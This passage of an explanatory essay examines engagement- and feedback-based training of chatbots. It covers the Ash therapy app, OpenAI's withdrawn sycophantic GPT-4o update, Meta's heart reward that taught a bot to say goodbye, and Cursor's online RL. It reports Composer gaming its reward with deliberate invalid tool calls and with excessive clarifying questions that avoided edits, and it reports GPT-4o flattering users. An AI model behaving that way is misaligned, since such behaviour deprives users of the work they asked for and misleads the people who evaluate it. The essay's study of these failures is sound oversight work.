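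A second study of Ash found a much weaker link. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 users for four weeks. Ten more days of use was associated with life satisfaction 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for starting scores. Days of use explained about 1% of the remaining variation in life satisfaction, relationships and sleep. The study had no control group and included only people who were still answering surveys in week 4.

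For ChatGPT, the association was reversed. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Neither association establishes cause and effect, since people may use a chatbot more because it is helping them or because they are getting worse.

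Even if using Ash helps people recover, that wouldn't show that a prompt that increases use also improves recovery. If people return because the new prompt gives better advice, they may well benefit, but they may also return because it makes Ash more pleasant to talk to.

A randomized trial suggests that this distinction matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make it act more or less like a friend. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones left people 6.0 points (out of 100) sadder when conversations ended and 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional health differed between the groups by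 no more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

The friendlier versions' lead in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A score based on the next day would measure that lead near its peak.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a chatbot can increase users' wish to return without improving their wellbeing. It isn't evidence that Ash harms anyone, because it used a general-purpose model and measured only the wish to return. Participants followed a fixed schedule, so actual returns weren't measured.

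The published extracts from Ash's final prompt are somewhat reassuring. They instruct Ash to give practical help when the user asks for it, to drop a topic on request and not to look for hidden emotions behind a complaint about a dog. Users would probably welcome these changes. But the extracts don't explain "active identity construction", which had the largest measured gain.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

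On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the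 ratings contributed.

The new model generally did well in offline tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, four employees said users were also more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the user data.

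A retention score like the one used for Ash would therefore have favoured the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of its ratings, but Meta has done so for a similar signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart from the user, as about one in 1,000 do. Over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed change in hearts. The researchers then added the prediction to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on at least a million live prompts each:

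| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye. With the larger reward, it sometimes did so in reply after reply. The 28% rise in hearts was measured in a randomized test on new traffic, but part of it may have come from reward hacking. Meta couldn't have predicted this from the correlation of 0.95, because nobody had trained those ten versions to earn hearts.

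### Cursor's training on live coding

The coding company Cursor retrains its models on live use several times a day. Its system Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns

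0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so it pays to show one only when p is above 25%. The actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mostly cut suggestions that users didn't want, which was the purpose of the reward.

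*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for editing code on request. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs regression tests and releases the new version, in about five hours. Speed matters because training on data from an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

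In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because of the shorter wait.

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one. If a good edit scores +1, a bad one scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, attempting the edit scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call has no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

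The second was harder to recognize as cheating. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing was stable, though it doesn't say exactly how. Tab had been right to learn to hold back because its suggestions were unrequested, but Composer's users had asked for an edit.

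### Faults that users like, and harm that comes later

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live use than on a benchmark, because people who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. That is plausible for code, since a programmer who wants an edit and gets another question will notice and may complain. Flattery is different because users may enjoy it. In OpenAI's A/B test, flattery came with good ratings and more frequent visits, so more data of the same kind would have made the company more confident.

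Some harm takes longer to appear than any of these tests lasted. Most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, but an edit can stay in the code for months before someone finds a security hole in it. Other harm falls on people who never use the application and so can't rate its responses. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the damage.

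Zhu and colleagues say that clinical outcomes develop too slowly to be used for testing every change, and that a team has to evaluate them for the whole system. The team could keep a small random group on an old prompt for several months and then survey both groups. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 completed surveys per group. The team would also have to reach people who had stopped using the app. Otherwise, a prompt that kept more unhappy users from leaving could look harmful just because more of them answered the survey.

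A long-term comparison group would also reveal gradual drift. If sycophancy rose by 10% in each cycle, too little to notice in a two-day test, it would more than double in eight cycles. This didn't happen with Ash, whose rate stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. OpenAI had more trouble finding a sound version to restore. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the one it chose was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time.

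Ash's sycophancy check caught a fault that OpenAI's release tests had missed a year earlier, but such a check works only for faults that someone has thought to measure. The published checks on Ash don't cover emotional dependence, for example. Cursor found that Composer was asking too many questions by tracking how often the model edited code, which was not itself the reward. The furniture shop could likewise track how often its bot issues refunds, asks questions or hands a customer over to a person, and have someone read the conversations whenever one of these rates changes sharply after an update.
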